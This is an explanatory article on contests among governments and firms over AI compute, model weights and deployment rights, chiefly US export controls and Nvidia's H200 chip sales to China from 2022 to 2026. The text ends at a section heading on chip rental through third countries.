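# Power struggles over AI compute, model weights and deployment rights among states and firms

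## What is contested, and what gives each side power

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers. A developer produces these numbers through training, which means processing huge amounts of text and other data on specialised chips, and then uses similar chips to run the finished model for customers. Each step depends on something that somebody else may own, license or forbid. In October 2022 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how export control law then moved from chips to model weights, and later to the models themselves. Meanwhile, firms have fought over the same things with governments and with one another.

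States and firms are fighting over compute, data, model weights, the right to deploy a model, and the authority to decide which uses are too dangerous. Each side's power depends largely on whether outsiders can copy what it controls and whether it can withdraw access after granting it.

### Five things to control

Compute means the chips, servers and data-centre capacity, owned or rented, that developers use to train and run models. It is the easiest of the five to control, for reasons that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out. Large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, which draw a conspicuous amount of electricity. Officials can count chips and rate their performance, and because chips are physical objects, sellers can supply them to one buyer and withhold them from another. Very few companies can design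 the chips, fabricate them, or build the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A seller cannot easily recover a chip after shipping it, but a company that rents out compute can cut off a customer's access.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that in December 2025 they used the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100s respectively (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of compute), nearly all of it in other companies' data centres. Anthropic rents some of its compute from SpaceX, which has an AI developer of its own. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up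 from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not capture every owner. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

Publishers hold some of the data used to train models, and so do companies whose users produce it by writing messages or clicking on things. Anyone who can read data can usually copy it. Its owner can stop supplying new data but cannot easily remove what a trained model has already learned. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who named data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad", thought data was overrated as a strategic chokepoint. He was thinking about rivalry between countries. Data may be a stronger chokepoint between firms, since a platform with a live stream of data that exists nowhere else can deny rivals access to it.

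Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, because nobody can recall copies once they reach other people's machines. The developer of an open-weight model deliberately gives up this control by letting anyone download the weights. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Whoever controls compute can partly limit the use of weights outside the developer's control, because running a large model for many users takes many chips. This limits small or specialised models much less, as Sastry and colleagues concede.

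Deployment rights are the legal, contractual or practical power to offer or use a model for particular users and purposes, and no single party holds them alone. A bank that wants to use a model needs the developer's consent, which comes with a usage policy (the developer's terms on what customers may do). It may also need a cloud company to host the model and a regulator that does not object. Any of these parties can block the bank's use. If customers use the model over the internet on machines the developer controls, a refusal can take effect in minutes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two models for all users after the US government demanded a licence for foreign access. A developer cannot remotely switch off a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machines.

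The authority to decide which uses are too dangerous to allow is also contested. Legislatures, agencies, developers and large customers who refuse a supplier's restrictions all claim it. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, the director of the US National Security Agency decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Nobody needs to copy this authority, because several bodies can claim it at once. A higher authority can take it away, as when federal law displaces state law (preemption), but a government can give up a rule without giving up the power to make one. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access, then later rescinded it. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that the rescission left the underlying legal authority intact.

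### Who has leverage

Four kinds of actor take part in these disputes. The first is governments, including their security services, which can refuse export licences. As customers, they can also put pressure on a firm by buying from a competitor or, in the United States, by designating the firm a supply-chain risk, which allows agencies to exclude its products from government contracts. They can also classify information, and so control who can take part in the argument.

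Within the law, chip makers and data-centre owners choose whom to supply and on what terms. AI developers write contract terms and can withdraw service from customers who break them. Platform owners control the operating systems, app stores or messaging services through which people might reach a rival's model. These categories overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, develops models and runs one of the two main phone operating systems.

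Using any of these means causes a loss, which may fall on someone other than the party using it. When a government refuses a licence, the chip maker loses the sale, so chip makers take a keen interest in licensing policy. A developer that withdraws service loses revenue and gives its remaining customers a reason to arrange a second supplier.

### How an export control works

An export control forbids selling or transferring certain items to certain places or users, or for certain purposes, without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system for chips. It publishes a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. The exporter finds the number for its product, uses it to check whether it needs a licence for the destination and customer, and applies if it does. BIS can approve the application, refuse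 it, or approve it with conditions.

The list uses performance thresholds for AI chips. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,000, and so does one that performs 250 trillion 16-bit operations. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

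*The LLM Mirage* suggests that controls centre on compute partly because agencies already know how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure. Controlling what happens after shipment is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to verify how a buyer uses the chips, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a forbidden customer from renting equivalent capacity or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, which leaves a gap for remote access, where a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre without receiving them.

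US export controls also apply to disclosures inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its office, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) set out the rule, which covers technology and source code but not object code (the compiled form that a machine runs). Conversations and equipment inspections count if they reveal the technology. The engineer's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

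The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected people, such as refugees. It also does not cover fundamental research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. The bureau says it approves an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions, which usually include a yearly report on the person's immigration and employment status. This system depends on the employer having a manageable number of foreign staff, a passport copy for each, and time to apply for them one by one, so it is poorly suited to an online service whose operator may not know its users' nationalities.

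### Hubs, and why others build around them

Export controls work only if the buyer has no other supplier. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how this kind of dependence arises and called it "weaponised interdependence". In many networks, newcomers prefer to connect to the members that already have the most connections. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and leaving them becomes difficult because everyone else still uses them. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977; by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted a faster replacement for telex, but they built a system that governments could use against their enemies.

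Whoever has authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs legal or physical reach over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that reach. In finance the United States, with its allies, had both, and so could watch and exclude. On the internet it could watch (a former NSA director, Michael Hayden, called it "a home game for us") but had no legal mechanism to make American companies cut others out of the network. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition for any "actor" with such a position, so it can include a cloud company or the owner of an app store.

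Advanced chips fit the theory well. So few firms make the chips and the lithography machines that a government with authority over one of them can deny supplies to everyone further down the chain. But these firms are in more than one country (ASML, which makes the lithography machines, is Dutch), so the United States needs allies. Governments could also monitor the use of rented compute, and Sastry and colleagues discuss making cloud providers report large training runs. Model weights fit the theory badly once copies circulate widely. Farrell and Newman say the oil market has too many sellers for any single point of control, and the same is true of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

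Scholars disagree about whether hubs last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in an older account of interdependence that Farrell and Newman dispute, expected several hubs to exist and lopsided networks to even out over time. The five big owners' share of compute rose between 2024 and 2025, which shows no sign of evening out yet. But two years is a short period, and share of chips is only a rough measure of position in a network.

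Farrell and Newman themselves expect that using this power will erode it. Before anyone has cut off a supply, a buyer has little reason to pay for a worse or more expensive alternative. After a cut-off, or even a credible threat of one, the alternative also serves as insurance. Customers who have not been harmed can reason the same way. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chip makers in general. The process is slow because states stay in a network for as long as leaving is worse for them than staying, and because a chip industry takes a long time to build. Farrell and Newman see allies as the greater danger to American power, because allies are the most likely to control hubs of their own or to be able to set up rivals to existing ones. Sastry and colleagues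 also list decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute.

The theory does not determine how tightly a government should restrict sales. Selling freely keeps customers dependent, but it also makes them stronger in the meantime. If the government blocks sales, customers lose access to the goods, and demand for their own substitutes grows. People who accept the whole theory can still disagree about chip exports because they differ over how soon the substitutes will arrive and how good they will be.

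### Regulatory capture

Governments use these powers in the public's name, and industries try to turn them to their own advantage. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" is now associated with him, although he never used it in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

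Stigler thought a politically strong industry would usually prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract new rivals to share it, while a barrier protects existing firms. Industries also try to restrict substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A licensing scheme for advanced AI could work as an entry barrier if only the largest developers could afford to comply.

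Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this test much too easy to meet, since a regulation can help an industry by accident or as a by-product of helping the public. They define capture as what happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that critics could in principle prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry meant to cause this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

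This standard rules out much of the evidence offered for capture. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome, and does not establish what the commission did. By the same reasoning, a chip maker that wins permission to sell in China and a developer whose foreign rivals lose access to chips have both gained from policy, but neither gain shows capture by itself.

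Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement.

The test's main weakness is that it relies on the public interest, which people define to suit themselves. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggested defining it by the purposes in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That helps less where Congress has passed no statute on the question, as is often the case with frontier AI. Evidence of intent is also scarce. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring it will miss some real cases, and in AI the documents that would settle the matter are often secret.

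### Classification, trade secrecy and contractual silence

A refusal to release information looks the same to outsiders whatever the reason for it. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, an export-control page of a US national laboratory, lists three grounds for limiting the release of information: government restrictions such as classification, intellectual property protection, and confidentiality agreements.

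The power to classify information belongs to the state. Governments use it to keep adversaries from learning what they know and how they found out. A published account of exactly which cyber skills worry the NSA, for example, would be useful to an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply a standard fairly, or whether the standard makes sense. Farrell and Newman's account of American internet surveillance shows that this lack of scrutiny can last a long time. The programmes drew on relationships with technology companies that neither the government nor the companies disclosed, and legal reform came only after Edward Snowden's revelations.

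Firms keep their methods as trade secrets so that competitors cannot copy them for free. A patent also protects an invention, but the inventor has to publish it. Secrecy prevents the public from checking what firms claim about themselves, and sometimes from learning even basic facts. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI has to estimate Google DeepMind's capacity from indirect evidence, and its 90% range for December 2025 is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator who wanted to base a rule on a company's total compute would be starting from estimates like this.

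A confidentiality clause binds only the parties that agreed to it. It lets a developer show an unreleased model to an outside tester, or lets two firms negotiate without alerting a third. But a tester who finds something alarming may then need the developer's permission to disclose it, and the customers or members of the public whom the problem affects had no part in the agreement. The parties can agree to lift the clause at any time, so when a company says it cannot comment, it is worth asking whether it is bound by a law or by a contract it signed.

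## Selling American AI chips to China, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, the United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, allowed sales of a weaker chip, blocked them, allowed them again, and then approved a chip almost six times as powerful as the weaker one. Few of the approved chips reached the companies that wanted them. The Chinese government limited imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping chips it had permission to sell.

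### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 controls allowed Nvidia to sell China chips that fell below certain performance thresholds, so it designed chips to meet those limits. By 2025 one of these, the H20, was the best chip it could legally export to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Its American rival AMD expected charges of up to $800 million over its MI308 chip.

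By July the administration had changed its mind. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese companies could already get chips as good as the H20, according to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, thought the H20 was far better than anything China could make. The government allowed the sales in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to use the chip, citing security concerns. Some analysts thought this was a tactic to get a better chip, according to *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

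In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, complained that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero and blamed American policy, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Chinese policy also contributed to the fall. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) reports that around the same time Beijing barred government-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

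Nvidia also wanted to sell China a slimmed-down version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked the plan shortly before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Huang saw Trump again in early December, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it was almost six times as powerful as the H20.

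### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

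To meet the first conditions, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, equivalent to 2,625 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not qualify by designing a new chip just under the limits. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, as do weaker chips.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and officials still presume denial if a company ships the same chips to China from anywhere else. Nvidia has its H200s made in Taiwan, so it must bring them to the United States before sending them to China. On 14 January, the day after the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff by proclamation, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. According to Financial Express, the tariff applies to H200s bound for China when they enter the United States. This is how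 the government collects the share that Trump announced. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import duty is probably easier to defend than the 15% levy on H20 sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* had suggested that Congress might examine whether the government had authority to take proceeds from licensed chip sales.

Exporters also have to show that sales to China will not delay any US order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers. Volume is limited too. For each model, such as the H200, the combined TPP of chips shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half that of chips shipped to US customers for use in the country since the model went on sale. An older chip therefore starts with a large allowance, which stops growing once American customers move on to newer models. Nvidia and AMD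 later requested licences for more than 3.4 million chips. To ship them all within the limit, they would have needed to sell more than 6.8 million of the same models in the US.

The buyer checks are the longest part. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military user or purpose, and describe the site's physical security and how the buyer will screen its own customers. It must also list any intended remote users based in, or with a parent company in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's agreement to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application.

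Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. It may test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

The laboratory test is easy to verify, but it doesn't show what happens to a chip afterwards. For that, the bureau relies mainly on information that the Chinese buyer gives to Nvidia or AMD, both of which want to make the sale. The bureau promises to check the certifications routinely, but this is harder now because, according to Tom's Hardware, it has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff.

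### Approved, shipped and admitted

An American licence permits a sale, but Nvidia still has to ship the chips and the Chinese government still has to let them in. The figures for these stages differ so much that quoting only one can easily give a badly wrong impression.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records on 19 November 2026. They show that the bureau had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips across 21 applications as of 11 May, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). This was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. In February, a Commerce official had told the same committee that, to his knowledge, the department had approved none, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. If he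 was right, the bureau granted all of these licences within about three months.

Nearly a third of the approved chips, 272,000, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list throughout the period when officials were approving licences, which weakens critics' objections to the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, as Eastland and Ford explain in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The January rule also uses the Commerce Department's definition of a military user and does not mention the Pentagon's list. Alibaba received permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for.

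Mast was more worried about two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called fakes set up for smuggling. New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). If officials approved sales through these companies, the buyer checks failed at a basic level. Mast said such approval would be "of tremendous concern".

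Shipments were much smaller than approvals. By May Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the roughly ten Chinese companies with clearance, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. As Financial Express points out, that sum covers all licensed Hopper products for data centres, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200, although people have often attributed all of it to that chip.

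Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in autumn 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. In July, The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

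The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At that price $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Sales in the previous quarter were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they explain little of the difference. Perhaps most of the chips in Hong Kong still belonged to Nvidia or had reached intermediaries through sales that it did not count as Chinese. The estimate might also be too high, as it comes from two unnamed people. In any case, 879,868 is a poor measure of how much computing power China gained from the policy.

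### Why Beijing turned chips away

By December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to keep up with American ones, but it also wants Chinese chip makers such as Huawei and Cambricon to have customers. Buying H200s helps Alibaba compete with American companies, but it may also lead Alibaba to buy fewer chips from Huawei.

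How much this matters depends on how good the domestic chips are. They are often good enough for inference (running a finished model), but training is harder. Reuters' sources said in December 2025 that no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training, and Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said the leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for it. Reuters was still reporting this gap in autumn 2026. Nvidia's software is another reason to prefer its chips.

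Moolenaar thought the gap might even widen. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes his letter to Lutnick, in which he argued that Huawei's recent progress came from a chip it had illegally obtained from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories.

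Chinese demand for Nvidia chips also suggests that domestic chips are not yet a full replacement. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and need no special permission from Washington. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price.

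Beijing has responded by rationing purchases. In December 2025 officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). A month later they told companies to pause purchases. They then approved a first batch, but Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review* reported that the conditions were so restrictive that customers with approval were not placing orders. By July 2026 officials were telling companies to buy only limited numbers for training and to prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

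Almost all of this comes from unnamed sources, because Chinese ministries have announced very little of it and rarely answer questions. One exception is Nvidia, which told American regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted licensed H200 sales, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). In public, Chinese officials have mostly talked about Washington's restrictions. In November they warned that further limits on chip exports would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express. China can also bargain with its supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and Tom's Hardware expected Trump and Xi to discuss them alongside chips when they met.

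Beijing's caution makes sense because Washington cut off the H20, a chip that Chinese companies were already buying, and then restored it a few months later for a fee. A customer treated this way has good reason to pay more for a domestic supplier, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts. Much of the burden of this caution falls on Chinese companies, which are competing now and cannot wait for Huawei.

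### Nvidia's halt and Huang's departure

Huang had led the campaign to sell to China. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he never gave her confidential information. The relationship matters for export policy because he was lobbying for looser controls while a company she had helped run was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

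Five days later Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. Beijing's restrictions could alone explain it, since earlier shipments had ended up in a Hong Kong warehouse. So could the political mood in Washington, where the Commerce Department had moved the day before to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls the same day Kress spoke.

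Nvidia could easily afford to stop. The $2.4 billion was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, and that revenue had more than doubled in a year. The Chinese market that Huang had called irreplaceable was worth less to Nvidia than a few weeks of growth elsewhere, partly because two governments had kept it small.

Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and it did so 11 days after he resigned, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Huang denied that the president had pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that the board members had been easy to convince once the share price started to fall.

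In his first testimony after returning, Huang accepted that there must be "boundaries" and that not every sale should go ahead (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). But according to Mast, he told the House committees that Nvidia should be able to sell Blackwell chips in China (also reported in Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*). On 3 December he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

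### Did Nvidia capture the policy?

Critics in both parties have accused the administration of putting Nvidia's profits ahead of national security. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that would be capture only if Nvidia deliberately turned the policy away from the public interest.

The public interest is easier to define here than in most disputes over AI, because Congress has passed a statute on it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it US policy to restrict exports "which would make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", a passage quoted by the office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee. The H200 can train advanced models, so a policy of selling it to China at least needs explaining. Nvidia's intent is also clear, since Huang argued for the sales in public for years and discussed them with Trump days before the decision.

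Nvidia also appears to have tried to shape the terms. In January 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, joined a call with more than a dozen officials working on the conditions for H200 exports. He told them he had been in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and said, "He wants this to go fast." Semafor reported this from people with access to a detailed account of the call, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Under the proposed conditions, sellers would have had to know who their cloud customers were before shipping, and to vet anyone who bought more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the first requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips.

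Nvidia also consulted its Chinese customers. According to a House committee summary of Teter's testimony in December, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. They suggested edits, and Kessler then asked Teter to summarise what the Chinese companies wanted on a call with US agencies. The Commerce Department replied that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and that the resulting conditions were robust. The conditions were meant to constrain the buyers, though a regulator does need to know whether a buyer can comply. The public learned of the buyers' part in the drafting almost a year later.

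Critics also cite Nvidia's reported $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom. Huang testified that the White House requested the donation. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who questioned him, said Nvidia gave the money while the administration was reviewing chip export policy, and that Huang denied any connection. The timing justifies an investigation but does not by itself show that the donation affected the decision.

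Nvidia also lost on several points. The administration never let it sell Blackwell chips to China, and the H20 restriction in 2025 cost it billions. In February 2026 the State Department was holding up H200 licences because it wanted tougher conditions. One person told the Financial Times that this was "frustrating Nvidia". Officials approved only a quarter of the chips requested, though the volume limit may explain some of the shortfall. A captured agency would probably not have taken months to approve the first sale. The published rule also still requires exporters to list Chinese remote users, although Teter objected to a similar requirement.

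Nvidia had unusual access and used it to argue for weaker conditions, but the evidence doesn't establish full capture. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how far Nvidia succeeded. Comparing the draft conditions with the final ones would help, but neither set is public. Even the approval figures are public only because Mast used a power in the 2018 act that lets his committee publish licence information when withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. Publishing such data is unusual, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted messages, including his correspondence with the president, so some of the evidence may be gone.

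### Was it meant to keep China dependent?

The administration justifies H200 sales by saying they would hurt Chinese chip makers. Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Lutnick reportedly saw the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead in AI. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", MeriTalk reported. Huang makes the same argument in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), telling senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

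Beijing's reaction is the best evidence that this could have worked. Chinese officials worried that access to the H200 would slow their own chip industry, as Trump said he wanted, and they were prepared to hold back their leading AI companies to prevent it. The 2 million orders suggest that Chinese companies would have bought as many H200s as they could get.

But the rule is poorly designed to keep China dependent on American chips. That would take a reliable and plentiful supply, whereas the rule limits volume, adds a 25% tariff, and lets officials decide each licence. The bureau said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States, which is a reason to sell less. Washington also had reason to expect resistance from Beijing, which had told companies to avoid the H20 only months earlier. Some officials may have sincerely wanted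 dependence, but the policy they adopted was a compromise with colleagues who wanted to sell nothing. It gave Chinese companies too few chips for them to abandon domestic suppliers, and reminded them that Washington could stop the supply.

Huang told Congress in December 2026 that banning all sales would push China to build its own industry. China was already building one under the partial ban of 2022, and it kept favouring domestic chips after Washington approved the H200. Beijing wanted technological self-reliance anyway, so it is hard to say how much another policy would have sped up or slowed the industry's growth.

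### Was it a concession in trade talks?

The timing of Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China suggests a bargain. He approved them soon after trade negotiations with China and a meeting with Xi, and said Xi had indicated approval of the plan. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials had already worried about exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or government revenue. They pointed out that the United States had previously refused to negotiate with China on such terms. In December 2025, Warren and Meeks asked the Commerce Department for the text of any agreement between the two governments.

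Trump's officials also wanted to keep their freedom to bargain. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42–2 to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to tighten control over chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). Sacks objected that it would "take away President Trump's authorities", according to Forkast. Later in the year Lutnick warned colleagues that tighter restrictions could set off a trade war, according to an Axios report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. Axios also reported that he and Kessler had resisted acting against suspected diversion even after Trump approved such action. The Commerce Department denied one part of this account, that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a confrontation.

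If allowing H200 sales to China was a concession, it is hard to see what the United States received in return. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under Biden, said at the time that it seemed to have got little of consequence. Beijing also treated the chips as more of a problem than a benefit, and left most of them in Hong Kong. Permission to buy might still have been worth something to Beijing, which could choose when to use it and cite it in later negotiations. Rubio also blocked the Blackwell sale just before the leaders met, which counts against a simple exchange because Blackwell chips would have been a much more valuable offer.

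No published document links the H200 to a Chinese promise, so this explanation has the weakest direct evidence of the three. But it is compatible with the other two, since Trump could have accepted Nvidia's argument about dependence and also wanted to please Xi. Lutnick backed the sales and ran the department that licensed them, so he is well placed to say which considerations mattered. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Meeks plans further public hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

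## Renting restricted chips through data centres in third countries

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in another country. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could legally buy the chips and install them. The Chinese customer could then send its data and programs over the internet and receive the results. *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* (Horsley, 2026) compares this to living where gambling is illegal and using a gambling website based where it is legal. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for large arrangements of this kind.

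### Why renting was legal

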